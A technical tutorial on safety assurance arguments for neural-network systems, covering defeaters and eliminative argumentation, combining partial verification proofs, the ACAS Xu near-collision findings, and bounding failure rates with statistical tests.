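Goodenough and Weinstock's simplest example quantifies the gap between model and system. A physical triangle has sides of 3 and 4 that meet at a right angle, and the claim is that the third side is 5. Pythagoras' theorem proves the claim, since √(3² + 4²) = 5.

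No physical side is exactly 5, so the claim needs a tolerance and a confidence level. Goodenough and Weinstock take "is 5" to mean "lies within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence". The measurements have errors too. The sides are 3 ± 0.02 and 4 ± 0.02 and the angle is 90 ± 1 degrees, each with 99% confidence. For a triangle that may not have a right angle, the third side is

C = √(A² + B² − 2AB·cos θ)

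The effect of the errors can be worked out by hand:

1. An error of 0.02 in the side of length 3 changes C by about 3/5 of that, or 0.012.
2. An error of 0.02 in the side of length 4 changes C by about 4/5 of that, or 0.016.
3. An error of one degree in the angle changes C by about 0.0419.
4. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as √(0.012² + 0.016² + 0.0419²), which is about 0.046.

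Goodenough and Weinstock give the result as 5 ± 0.05 with 99% confidence. They find only 66% confidence for the claimed tolerance of ±0.02. Independent errors with a bell-shaped distribution would give about 73%, which is still far too low. The claim therefore fails as stated, although the theorem is correct.

The developer can widen the tolerance to 0.05 or measure the triangle more accurately. The angle is the obvious place to start because it contributes the most error. But even a perfect right angle would only just be enough, because the remaining error would be √(0.012² + 0.016²), which is exactly 0.02.

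Goodenough and Weinstock remark that they were fortunate to have a way of calculating this. The steering study has no such formula, because nobody knows how much the steering changes for a given difference between a blended frame and real fog. The developer can still state the claim with a tolerance and a confidence level, which makes it obvious that the theorem alone cannot establish the claim.

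### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, which prefers deductive steps and explicit side-claims, has exact rules for how a defeater affects an argument. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) call a defeater that nobody has investigated yet a "doubt". It can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". To investigate a doubt, someone turns it into a specific objection and builds a small argument, called a subcase, beneath it.

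If the subcase shows that the objection is right, the defeater is sustained, and the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system. If the subcase shows that the objection is wrong, the defeater is refuted, but it can stay in the diagram as a comment so that the next reviewer with the same worry finds the answer.

Every claim in the argument is true, false or unsupported. The main rules are:

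1. A claim is true if its supporting claims and its side-claim are all true. Otherwise it is usually unsupported.
2. An open or sustained defeater makes the claim it attacks unsupported, however much other support that claim has.
3. The claims above it then become unsupported as well, all the way to the top.
4. A refuted defeater has no effect.

A sustained defeater makes a claim unsupported rather than false because it may show only that the argument is flawed. If x2 can vary, the argument for the toy network fails, but x2 might never vary enough to push the output above 0.25.

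A defeater can also attack another defeater. Suppose an engineer objects that x2 can vary, citing a wiring diagram that shows a sensor on that input. A colleague might reply that the diagram is for last year's circuit board and that the current board holds x2 at 0. This reply is a second-level defeater, and if it is right, it refutes the first. Merely denying the first defeater achieves nothing, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a second-level defeater has to raise a new concern.

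#### Exact defeaters

Most defeaters only raise doubts. An exact defeater is the strict negation of the claim it attacks, so refuting it shows that the claim is true. This lets a developer put an eliminative argument inside an ordinary one.

Bloomfield and colleagues use a newly installed electric light as an example. The positive argument is that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. The eliminative argument starts from "the light is faulty" and refutes every reason it could be. Any one faulty part would make the light faulty, so the eliminative argument joins these reasons with "or", while the positive argument joins its claims with "and".

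They then challenge the positive version with the doubt that three working parts might not be enough. Investigating this doubt shows that the argument covers only whether the light works today, not whether it will keep working, so the developer would have to add a branch about the future. The doubt was worth raising even though nobody found a fault in the light.

#### When to accept a doubt

A developer can also accept a defeater without refuting it, by designating it a residual risk and explaining why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. The rules then treat the defeater as false, just as if it had been refuted, so the claims above it can be true. Because the top claim's status doesn't show whether a defeater was refuted or accepted, a reviewer should also read the justification for every accepted defeater.

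Developers should not accept reduced confidence in a claim as their first response to evidence against it. When testing shows that a system sometimes fails in the cold, Goodenough and colleagues think the developer can only fix the system or narrow the claim, for example to "works reliably above freezing". Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, adds that the failure report may be wrong, and that a developer can also accept reduced confidence.

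### Should the main argument be positive or eliminative?

Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, think people who set out to prove a system safe are prone to confirmation bias. They cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after thirty years of flying, and that the case had become a paperwork exercise. They propose building the argument out of doubts from the start.

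Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive main argument, which developers and reviewers probe with defeaters until none remains active. They expect the layers of review in a regulated process to remove undue optimism. They also accept that negative arguments can help against bias, and anyone who wants to write a negative argument can use an exact defeater.

Positive and eliminative arguments differ little in logic, since refuting "the system is unsafe" establishes that it is safe. Both also require the author to justify a side-claim about completeness, either that the parts of a positive argument cover the whole or that the list in an eliminative argument covers every doubt. The two forms have also become more alike in practice. The original eliminative method did not let a claim rest on sub-claims, but Diemert and colleagues, who include two of the method's inventors, allow this because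 it is useful.

There is little evidence about which form works better. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, switched to eliminative induction for its 2018 certification after years of using GSN and Bayesian networks. The company found that it could doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and the assurance case seemed more honest to it. This is one company's impression of its own work, and the auditors had been satisfied with its earlier cases too.

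For partial proofs, the positive form makes a missing side-claim easier to notice. If every step must be deductive, the step from the verified set to all use is visibly invalid until someone writes the side-claim that connects them, whereas a list of doubts that omits the same point looks complete. Once the side-claim is written, the developer can look for defeaters of it.

### A defeater table for the steering network

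Suppose a developer wants to claim that the mixed-trained network from the steering study keeps the vehicle in its lane in fog on the arterial road. The network has no certificate for fog because one pattern of fog strengths violates the steering criterion.

| Defeater | Kind | Evidence that would settle it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car leaves its lane in full fog | Rebutting | Laps in full fog | Refuted in the simulator: worst offset 1.95 ft, limit 2.19 ft |
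| The car leaves its lane in thinner, even fog | Rebutting | Laps at several lower strengths | Open; average steering stays within tolerance at every even strength |
| The car leaves its lane in patchy fog | Rebutting | Laps in patchy fog | Open; the counterexample makes it more credible |
| The laps used different weights from the deployed car's | Undermining | Matching hashes | Open until there is a deployed car |
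| An acceptable average hides a large local error | Undercutting | A limit on the drift over every short stretch of road | Sustained: another network left its lane in fog with an average of 0.69 of the tolerance |
| Simulated fog differs from real fog | Undercutting | Steering on real foggy images | Open |
| The car drives faster than 20 mph | Undercutting | A speed limiter, or laps at higher speeds | Open |
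| Rounding on the car's processor changes the steering | Undercutting | A calculated limit on the rounding error | Could be accepted, if the limit is tiny compared with the tolerance of 0.0120 |

By the rules of Assurance 2.0, the claim is unsupported. It would still be unsupported if patchy fog were the only open row.

The developer could attack that row with a second-level defeater, arguing that real fog never changes in the worst possible way every 14 metres. This is plausible but needs evidence about how fog varies along a road. The developer could also object that the counterexample is a verifier bug, which would be easier to settle because it can be checked by running the network on the images in question.

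Narrowing the claim removes several rows from the table. If the claim is only that the network stays in its lane in the simulator, in full and even fog, on this road and at 20 mph, the doubts about thin fog, patches, real fog, speed and the deployed car no longer apply. But this claim is hardly more than a report of the laps, and no proof supports it. A developer who wants a broader claim can use the table to decide what to do next. Laps in thin and patchy simulated fog are easy to run, but images of real fog with known camera positions are much harder to get.

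Developers of frontier AI safety cases have begun to publish tables like this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes one that lists each defeater, the part of the argument it targets, and its status. One defeater is that an AI system may use strategies with no human analogue, so comparing it with human ability could understate the risk. This defeater is still open, but it weakens the case less than it would if the case relied only on the system's inability to cause harm, because the case also relies heavily on control measures. According to the paper, an open defeater marks where the case needs more evidence or argument and is not a sign that the case will fail. This is compatible with Assurance 2.0, in which an unsupported claim is unfinished and may well be true.

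### Recording defeaters

A one-line entry about a defeater often gives the next reader too little information. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers, derives 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and turns them into a one-page form. The form records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, and how the developer handles it. The defeater's status can be open, mitigated or residual.

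A drone example shows what the extra fields add. The claim is that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft and other hazards in the air. The argument had relied on the assumption that combining radar, optical and radio data provides redundancy, but the card records that combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies their shared errors. It also lists two limitations, that the proposed fix is not available on every type of drone and that some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

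A completed card still needs critical review. This card lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violations of a 2-second limit, and a reviewer would want to know why.

Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives nobody anything to investigate. They also warn of defeater hacking, in which someone fills a case with easy doubts and leaves out the hard ones. The form cannot prevent this. They have published 14 cards but have not yet tested with users whether the cards help people find or resolve problems.

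### Language models that propose defeaters

Finding defeaters takes experience and imagination, and people are bad at doubting their own work, so researchers have tried using language models to find them. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases and compared its suggestions with 123 defeaters that people had written. Most of those defeaters concerned the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the rest concerned a drone's battery.

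The model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, many of which challenged an implicit assumption in the claim. For example, one claim is that the collider's protection system reacts to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The model missed the human analysts' question of whether that is the right signal to monitor. Such misses are worrying for anyone relying on a partial proof, because the dangerous assumption is often unstated.

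The model also made five useful suggestions that were missing from the battery case. One was that a drone might use extra power dodging birds, which do attack drones. Other suggestions were far-fetched, such as problems caused by budget constraints.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on 171 model-generated defeaters for the same collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52% were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% could not be fixed. In a separate study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their own cases. People and the model each found defeaters that the other had missed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the defeaters in these studies. Both are several generations old, and current models probably miss less.

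Viger argues that this is a safe use of language models because a mistaken suggestion creates false doubt instead of false confidence. That is true of a single suggestion, but a long list can lead people to believe the search was thorough even though it missed the one doubt that mattered.

It is also hard to say which suggestions are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two human reviewers had scored these defeaters, using Cohen's kappa:

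κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa (κ) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 scores (56%) for the reasons given in the cruise-control defeaters. Both gave the top score so often that chance alone would produce 57% agreement, so κ was −0.024. The highest κ for any part of either case was 0.442. κ tends to be low when most scores are the same, but 33 disagreements out of 75 is still a lot.

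Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to do the scoring and report an average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.84 out of 1. That figure overstates the classifier's usefulness, because on a test set made up mainly of defeaters the reviewers had disagreed about, it gave the top score about 92% of the time when judging what was wrong and why. A classifier that approves nearly everything is consistent, but it can't separate good defeaters from bad ones. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's (2025) caution that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

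### No list is complete

The obvious objection to this approach is that nobody can show that a list of defeaters is complete. Goodenough and colleagues concede this, since a system's environment may change or people may use it in ways nobody imagined. Developers can therefore only identify as many doubts as is reasonable and practicable, and they stop when further doubts are no longer credible. Goodenough and colleagues reply that every safety case involves deciding when to stop, and that writing down the doubts lets other people review that decision.

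Diemert and colleagues treat the completeness of the search for doubts as a claim that needs its own support. The developer argues that experienced people searched with a systematic method, and records any residual doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues set a higher standard. They want confidence that no overlooked doubt could change the decision, although they admit that this may depend on a hazard analysis, which can never be perfect.

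Part of the list of reasons the claim could be false can sometimes be complete. A sound proof rules out every counterexample within the verified set, including those nobody would have thought of. The rest of the list, which covers reasons the set, the model or the property might be the wrong one, remains incomplete.

Past failures can suggest reasons a claim could be false. Goodenough points out that evidence of the same type has the same weaknesses. Any result from a tool that scans code for errors is in doubt if the tool misses some errors, someone used it incorrectly, a reviewer dismissed a real error or part of the code was never analysed. A developer who cites a proof can start from a similar list: the wrong weights, different preprocessing, rounding, a verifier bug, unchecked proofs and a wrong specification.

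Two separate searches can also give a rough idea of how many defeaters are still missing. Suppose one team finds 20 defeaters and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so it may have found about half of all defeaters, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations this way. The estimate is too low if the teams share blind spots, and people who work in the same field usually do. For example, if both teams picture fog as an even haze, neither will list patchy fog as a defeater.

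## What follows when several partial guarantees are put together

A safety case often cites several proofs. A developer may have one certificate for fog and another for darkness, or one for the camera software and another for the brakes, and want to treat them as a single guarantee that covers all the conditions or components involved. Only some combinations amount to such a guarantee, and the developer can usually tell which by logic alone, before running the verifier again.

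### Rules that always hold

Four rules are safe as long as all the proofs are about the same version of the system:

1. A property proved on a set holds on every part of that set, because every input in the part is also in the whole.
2. The same property proved on sets A and B holds on their union, which contains every input that is in A, in B or in both. Any input in the union is in at least one of the two sets, and the proof for that set covers it.
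3. Two properties proved on the same set hold there together. For any input in the set, one proof gives the first property and the other gives the second.
4. Suppose one component turns every input in S into an output in T, and the next component has property P on every input in U. If T lies inside U, the two components in sequence have P for every input in S. The first component's output is in T, so it is in U, where the second proof applies.

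The union rule lets four proofs on quarters of an interval add up to a proof on the whole interval, provided each proves the same property. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports safety proofs for 177 regions of an aircraft collision-avoidance network's inputs. The proofs rule out every wrong piece of advice in 125 regions, but only particular ones in the other 52. They therefore establish the stronger property only on the union of the 125 regions.

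If a developer proves two properties on different sets, both are proven only where the sets overlap. So if 80% of test images have one certificate and 70% have another, the share with both could be anything from 50% to 70%. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) certifies a digit classifier against three sets of small changes. One set limits the change to each pixel, another the sum of all the changes, and the third the square root of the sum of their squares. The certified shares were 92.1%, 38.9% and 69.6%. From these figures alone, the share of images with all three certificates could be as low as 0.6%. The actual share, which could only be found by counting, was 38.5%.

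Developers can easily break the chain rule by a small amount. Suppose a camera network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and a proof shows that its error is at most 2 m for true distances from 10 to 50 m. Its estimates then lie between 8 and 52 m. If the proof for the braking software assumes estimates from 10 to 60 m, it doesn't cover estimates between 8 and 10 m. The developer can extend the braking proof down to 8 m, or claim safety only for true distances of at least 12 m. The two WPA2 proofs had a gap of this kind between the handshake and the encryption.

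### Inputs that vary together

The certificate for the toy network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) guarantees that the output stays within the limit of 0.25 when x2 = 0 and x1 is between 0 and 1. The formula is symmetric in x1 and x2, so a second certificate gives the same guarantee when x1 = 0 and x2 is between 0 and 1. But neither certificate covers (1, 1), where the output is 0.5, twice the limit.

Both certificates are true, but together they cover only two edges of a square and none of its area. They also contain no sign of the failure. Raising either input alone to 1 takes the sum inside the ReLU from −1.5 to −0.5, more than halfway to 0, but the ReLU outputs 0 for both sums.

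Varying more inputs at a time does not necessarily solve the problem. For example, the network ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 9.5) has ten inputs. If any one input stays at 0, the output is 0 however the other nine vary between 0 and 1. When all ten are 1, the output is 0.5. A developer could prove the property for every group of nine inputs and still miss this. Random testing would probably miss it too, because the output exceeds 0.25 in only about one part in four trillion of the ten-dimensional cube.

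The direct solution is to verify the property over both inputs jointly. For the two-input network, interval arithmetic proves the property on the square where both inputs go up to 0.875, because the output there is at most 0.875 + 0.875 − 1.5 = 0.25.

Separate results can also combine if they limit how fast the output changes. If the output rises by at most 1 per unit of each input everywhere in the square, it is at most x1 + x2, so the property holds wherever x1 + x2 is at most 0.25. This proof is valid but covers far less than the joint one. The limits have to hold throughout the square. The output doesn't change along the two certified edges, so a developer who measured the rates only there would wrongly conclude that the output is 0 everywhere.

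### Perturbations that occur together

The same thing happens with kinds of disturbance. A certificate for rotation covers rotated images and a certificate for brightness covers darkened ones, but neither covers an image that is both rotated and darkened. Jiang and colleagues call the share of images with all three of their certificates "union" accuracy. The term is correct but easy to misread, because the certificates cover each kind of change separately, not in combination.

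The order of the changes can also matter. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.4, one change adds 0.2 and the other multiplies by 1.5. Adding first gives 0.9, and multiplying first gives 0.8. A certificate for a combined disturbance should therefore state the order, or cover every order that can occur.

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) searched for combinations of changes to an image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation that make a classifier fail. Choosing the order of the changes, rather than applying them in a random order, increased the attacks' success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the larger ImageNet dataset. Networks trained to resist small pixel changes were fragile against these combinations. *CARBEN* (2022), a public demonstration, shows how predictions change with the order.

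Developers can train networks on combined disturbances, as Hsiung and colleagues did. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes chaining separately trained brightness and contrast models to produce training images with both changes. The resulting classifiers were nearly 25% more robust than the baselines. This result is test evidence, because a better attack might still succeed.

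Certified results for combined disturbances can differ greatly from results for single ones. One of Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks was certified on 36.6% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, but on none for rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with a slant of up to 2%. This does not show that the network fails on the combination, because the verifier may have produced looser bounds there. Another of their networks was certified on 35.0% of images for the rotation and 41.4% for the combination, so the rotation score is a poor guide to the combination score.

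#### What joint verification costs

Joint verification is possible but takes a lot of computation. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes verifying digit classifiers against rotations of up to 2 degrees, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%, all at once. Splitting each range into four pieces requires 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 runs of the verifier per image, and splitting each into ten requires 1,000. Verifying the three disturbances separately, with ten pieces each, would take 30 runs.

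A camera can move in six ways, three of position and three of angle. If the range of each is split into ten pieces, checking every combination takes a million runs per image. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive a formula that covers all six for flat objects such as road signs and runways. Their worked example varies only one, the camera's left-right angle.

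The network can change at the same time as its input, for example through a hardware fault. According to *NNV3* (2026), most earlier work varies only the inputs, but a newer method can vary the inputs and weights together.

#### A lap with fog and darkness

The steering study leaves combinations of conditions to future work. On its highway, the mixed-trained network has certificates for fog, night and low sun. None of them covers a foggy night, or even a lap that is foggy for the first half and dark for the second, although every frame on that lap belongs to one of the verified families.

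The reason is that the property is about the average over a whole lap. Fog in the first half could use up the entire tolerance, and darkness in the second half could use it up again, so the average could reach twice the tolerance. The developer can close this gap by taking the worst of the three conditions' bounds at each camera position and averaging those instead, using numbers the verifier has already computed.

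### The space between test points

Guarantees for boxes around test points give no information about the inputs between the boxes. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) shows how close a failure can be, using checks around five arbitrary input points on a network for aircraft collision avoidance. Around one point, the network's advice provably stays the same within a radius of 0.025, but an input within 0.05 changes it. Around another point, the advice stays the same within a radius of 0.1.

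Boxes cover a region if they leave no gaps, but the number needed grows as fast as when a verifier splits every input. Filling a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes 3.2 million boxes of radius 0.025.

### Claims that a list is complete

Each of these valid combinations gives a result about a list of cases. To extend that result to all use, the safety case needs a side-claim that the list is complete.

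*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses Holloway's example of a father who wants to know whether Tim, a teenager, is a safe driver. The argument is that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. All four could be true of a dangerous driver. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these topics are sufficient, and would want data on the risk factors for young men. They suggest keeping such knowledge outside the argument, in a body of theory that experts review separately. The argument then has to show that the theory is suitable and that the developer applied it properly.

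For a list of hazards, they would cite evidence that a competent team used accepted practice. This is reasonable, but a competent team can still miss something, so it helps to state the completeness claim itself in a form that an observation could refute. Compare two versions:

> All relevant driving conditions have been considered.

> Whenever the network is steering, the car is on one of the two listed roads, its speed is between 0 and 20 mph, and conditions are exactly one of clear, foggy or dark.

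Nobody can refute the first version, because the developer decides what is relevant, whereas a single foggy night is enough to refute the second. The developer can also tell from the second version what to monitor. The second version is obviously too strong for most real roads, and it is better to discover this while writing the safety case than afterwards.

How well a developer can support such a claim depends on what is on the list. If the list divides up a range of numbers, a program can check that it has no gaps, including at the boundaries. For example, "below 20 mph" and "above 20 mph" leave out exactly 20 mph. Sometimes the design makes the list complete. The early ACAS Xu system for aircraft always selects one of its 45 networks, so a property proved for all 45 holds whichever one is active. Katz and colleagues proved one property for 41 of them and ran out of time on the other four,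 so it is known which networks the proof doesn't cover.

A list of weather conditions has neither advantage. Its side-claim should specify who searched for conditions, where they looked, which ones they left out and why, and what the developer will do if a new one is found.

### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states the conditions a component needs and what it delivers when they hold. For the camera network, the assumption might be "the car ahead is 12 to 50 m away and the lens is clean", and the guarantee "the estimate is within 2 m of the true distance". Engineers verify each component against its own contract, then check that the guarantees of one component imply the assumptions of the next. This method applies the chain rule in a form that large teams can use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because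 building and verifying a faithful model of a complete system is generally intractable.

Learned components make the contracts harder to write. A verifier can't work with an assumption like "the lens is clean" because it doesn't define a set of pixel values, so the camera network's contract will probably depend on tests. The conclusion about the whole car then depends on those tests too, even if every other contract has a proof.

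Contracts can also cover behaviour over time. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee, each a logical formula about a run of the system, such as "the car never slows down". A run satisfies the contract if the assumption is false or the guarantee is true, and the tool can also work with the probability that a run satisfies the contract. This probability can be high even if the component often fails when its assumption holds. For example, if the assumption holds in 10% of runs and the guarantee fails in half of those, 95% of runs still satisfy the contract. A developer should therefore also report how often the assumption holds.

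#### When the words match but the meanings differ

Two contracts can appear to fit when they do not. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that contracts are insufficient if the interface between components does not preserve meaning. For example, the camera network may measure distance from the camera while the braking software measures it from the front bumper, 1.5 m further forward. Both use metres and the ranges match, but the car will stop 1.5 m too far forward. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "cross-layer non-compositionality" for verified components that fail when combined because their assumptions or interfaces are incompatible.

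#### Contracts that depend on each other

Suppose component A guarantees to output 0 if B outputs 0, and B guarantees to output 0 if A does. These guarantees don't establish that both output 0, because they also hold when both output 1. The conclusion does follow if both components output 0 at the first step and each guarantees to output 0 at any later step if the other output 0 one step earlier. Both then output 0 at the second step because they did at the first, and so on for every later step.

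Every system that steers itself has a loop like this. A lane-keeping network, for example, steers well on images taken near the middle of the lane, but it gets such images only if it steers well. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) analyzes the loop one step at a time. The method starts with a range of possible states, such as an arm at an angle of 45 to 50 degrees. It then computes limits on every pixel of the image, on the network's command, and on the next state, which is the starting point for the next step. It can handle different objects in the image moving in different ways at once, but as applied in the paper it leaves out changes in brightness and contrast. The paper tests it on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

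Such a proof usually covers only a limited time, but if the range of states after a step lies inside the range before it, the system can never leave that range, and the guarantee holds forever.

### ACAS Xu: correct advice and colliding aircraft

Every second, ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft to do nothing or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The early prototype replaced a table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks that take up less than 3 MB.

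In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of single network outputs. They proved six in full and refuted two, and the solver ran out of time on one property and part of another. The work was a major advance in verification, but the properties cover much narrower sets of inputs than their descriptions suggest. For example, one proved property is described as the network advising no action "if the intruder is sufficiently far away", but the formal version covers only about 0.08% of the directions in which the intruding aircraft could be heading.

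None of the properties is about whether the aircraft miss each other. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft at the same height less than 500 feet apart. One of the 2017 properties requires a strong right turn when an intruder at the same height is 250 to 400 feet away, so by this definition avoidance has already failed. Another covers an intruder straight ahead, at most 1,800 feet away and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. The proof shows that the networks never advise doing nothing in this case, but the aircraft will meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn moves one of them sideways by only about 22 feet.

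An analysis must include the aircraft's motion to determine whether the advice prevents collisions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) makes this point and reports proofs for two simplified systems modelled on ACAS X. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no proof for ACAS Xu yet covered every starting position.

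#### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran attempted that proof in 2022. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards:

1. Divide all near collisions into groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
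3. Run the networks on rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep the ones where the advice really does lead to the near collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which rules the group out, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.
5. If step 4 reaches that distance, replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

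Within about a minute, the method found near collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, and the system advised a turn as soon as it could, but too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path.

Simulation would have had trouble finding some of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft's heights converged, and only about seven ended in a near collision. In those seven, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 964 feet per second.

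The safety proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second has three restrictions. It applies to a modified system that rounds its inputs. It covers only speeds above about 680 mph, which is faster than an airliner cruises. It also checks for collisions only once per second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second.

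#### What the 2022 result contradicted

The near collisions are consistent with all the proofs from 2017, but they show that a system can give correct advice in the listed situations and still fail to keep aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues had not claimed otherwise, and left it to future work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

The result is also compatible with the designers' simulations, which measured how much the system reduces overall risk. A system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few. The networks were an early prototype, so the result does not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

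Later work has gone further for a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on an earlier proof that any controller is safe if its advice stays within certain limits, so it is enough to check the networks against those limits, without simulating the flight. The method covers an unlimited time horizon, and the analysis is exhaustive for intruders in level flight. For the original 45 networks, the 2026 verification competition still tests only single outputs.

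### Which combinations work

| What the developer has | What follows | What else a broader claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same property on A and on B | The property on the union of A and B | Support for the side-claim that A and B cover all use |
| One property on A, another on B | Both properties where A and B overlap | A proof of each property on the rest of the other set |
| Certificates for each input varying alone | The property along those lines | A joint proof, or limits on the rate of change that hold throughout the joint set |
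| Separate certificates for rotation and brightness | The property for either change alone | A proof for both changes together, in every order that can occur |
| Boxes around test points | The property inside the boxes | Boxes without gaps, or other evidence about the space between them |
| Limits on average steering over a lap, one for fog and one for night | The limit on laps with only one of the conditions | For laps that switch between them, an average of the worst bounds at each position; for foggy nights, a new proof |
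| A proved output range for one component and a proof for the next | Safety of the chain, if the range lies inside the next component's assumed inputs and means the same thing there | Otherwise, a tighter output range or a wider assumption |
| Two components that each rely on the other's guarantee | Nothing about the pair | A safe starting point, and guarantees that depend only on earlier moments |
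| Correct advice in listed situations | Correct advice in those situations | A proof that includes how the system moves and what it does next |

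## Accounting for the inputs that were not verified

No matter how many proofs a developer combines, a deployed system will usually meet inputs that none of them covers. The developer has to show that failures on those inputs are rare enough, using tests, a second verification tool, or a fallback that takes over from the network. In reliability engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a system has to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand.

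### Combining a proof with tests

Let v be the share of demands that fall in the verified set, and q the failure rate on all other demands. If the certificate rules out failures inside the set, then

probability of failure on demand = v·0 + (1 − v)·q = (1 − v)·q

Tests can put an upper limit on q. If the tests are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − q)^n, the formula that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) starts from. When q is greater than 3/n, this probability is below 5%. After n tests without a failure, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that q is at most 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 recommend statistical testing, according to *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022).

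Suppose that v is 0.92 and the system passes 3,000 random tests outside the verified set:

1. The failure rate outside the set is at most 3/3,000 = 0.001, with 95% confidence.
2. Only 0.08 of demands fall outside the set.
3. The probability of failure on demand is at most 0.08 × 0.001 = 0.00008.

Without a proof, 3,000 successful tests spread over all demands give a bound of 0.001, which is 12.5 times as high. Reaching 0.00008 by testing alone would take 37,500 tests without a failure.

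The proof lowers the bound only because it lets the developer concentrate the tests outside the set. If the developer still spreads the 3,000 tests over all demands, only about 240 fall outside the set. The limit on q is then 3/240 = 0.0125, and the total is 0.08 × 0.0125 = 0.001, the same as without the proof. The developer may also have to collect as many demands as it would without the proof. If the tests come from recordings of real use, it takes about 37,500 recorded demands to find 3,000 outside the set. The proof saves the work of running the other 34,500 and judging the results.

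### When the assumptions fail

The certificate has to be true, and any chance that it is false adds to the total. It also has to rule out failure, which a local robustness certificate does not do by itself.

The tests have to be independent and follow the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the system will meet in use, restricted here to inputs outside the verified set. For example, 3,000 consecutive frames from a camera that takes 25 per second show two minutes of driving, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit on q rises to about 0.0016 and the total to about 0.00013. Retraining the network to fix the fault would make both the tests and the certificate out of date.

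The developer also needs to know v, but usually has only an estimate. Suppose 920 of 1,000 recorded demands fall in the verified set. To have 95% confidence in the final bound, the developer can require 97.5% confidence in each of the bounds on v and q. At that level, up to 9.9% of demands may fall outside the set and q may be as high as 0.00123, so the final bound rises modestly, from 0.00008 to about 0.00012. Recording more demands would reduce this increase.

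A change in the profile can do much more damage. If the system moves to a place where only 70% of demands fall in the set, the bound becomes 0.0003, although neither the network nor the proof has changed. That figure holds only if the old tests still represent the demands outside the set. If 1% of demands were of a new kind that the tests never included, the network could fail on all of them, which would add 0.01, or 125 times the original bound.

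### Why other measures of coverage are misleading

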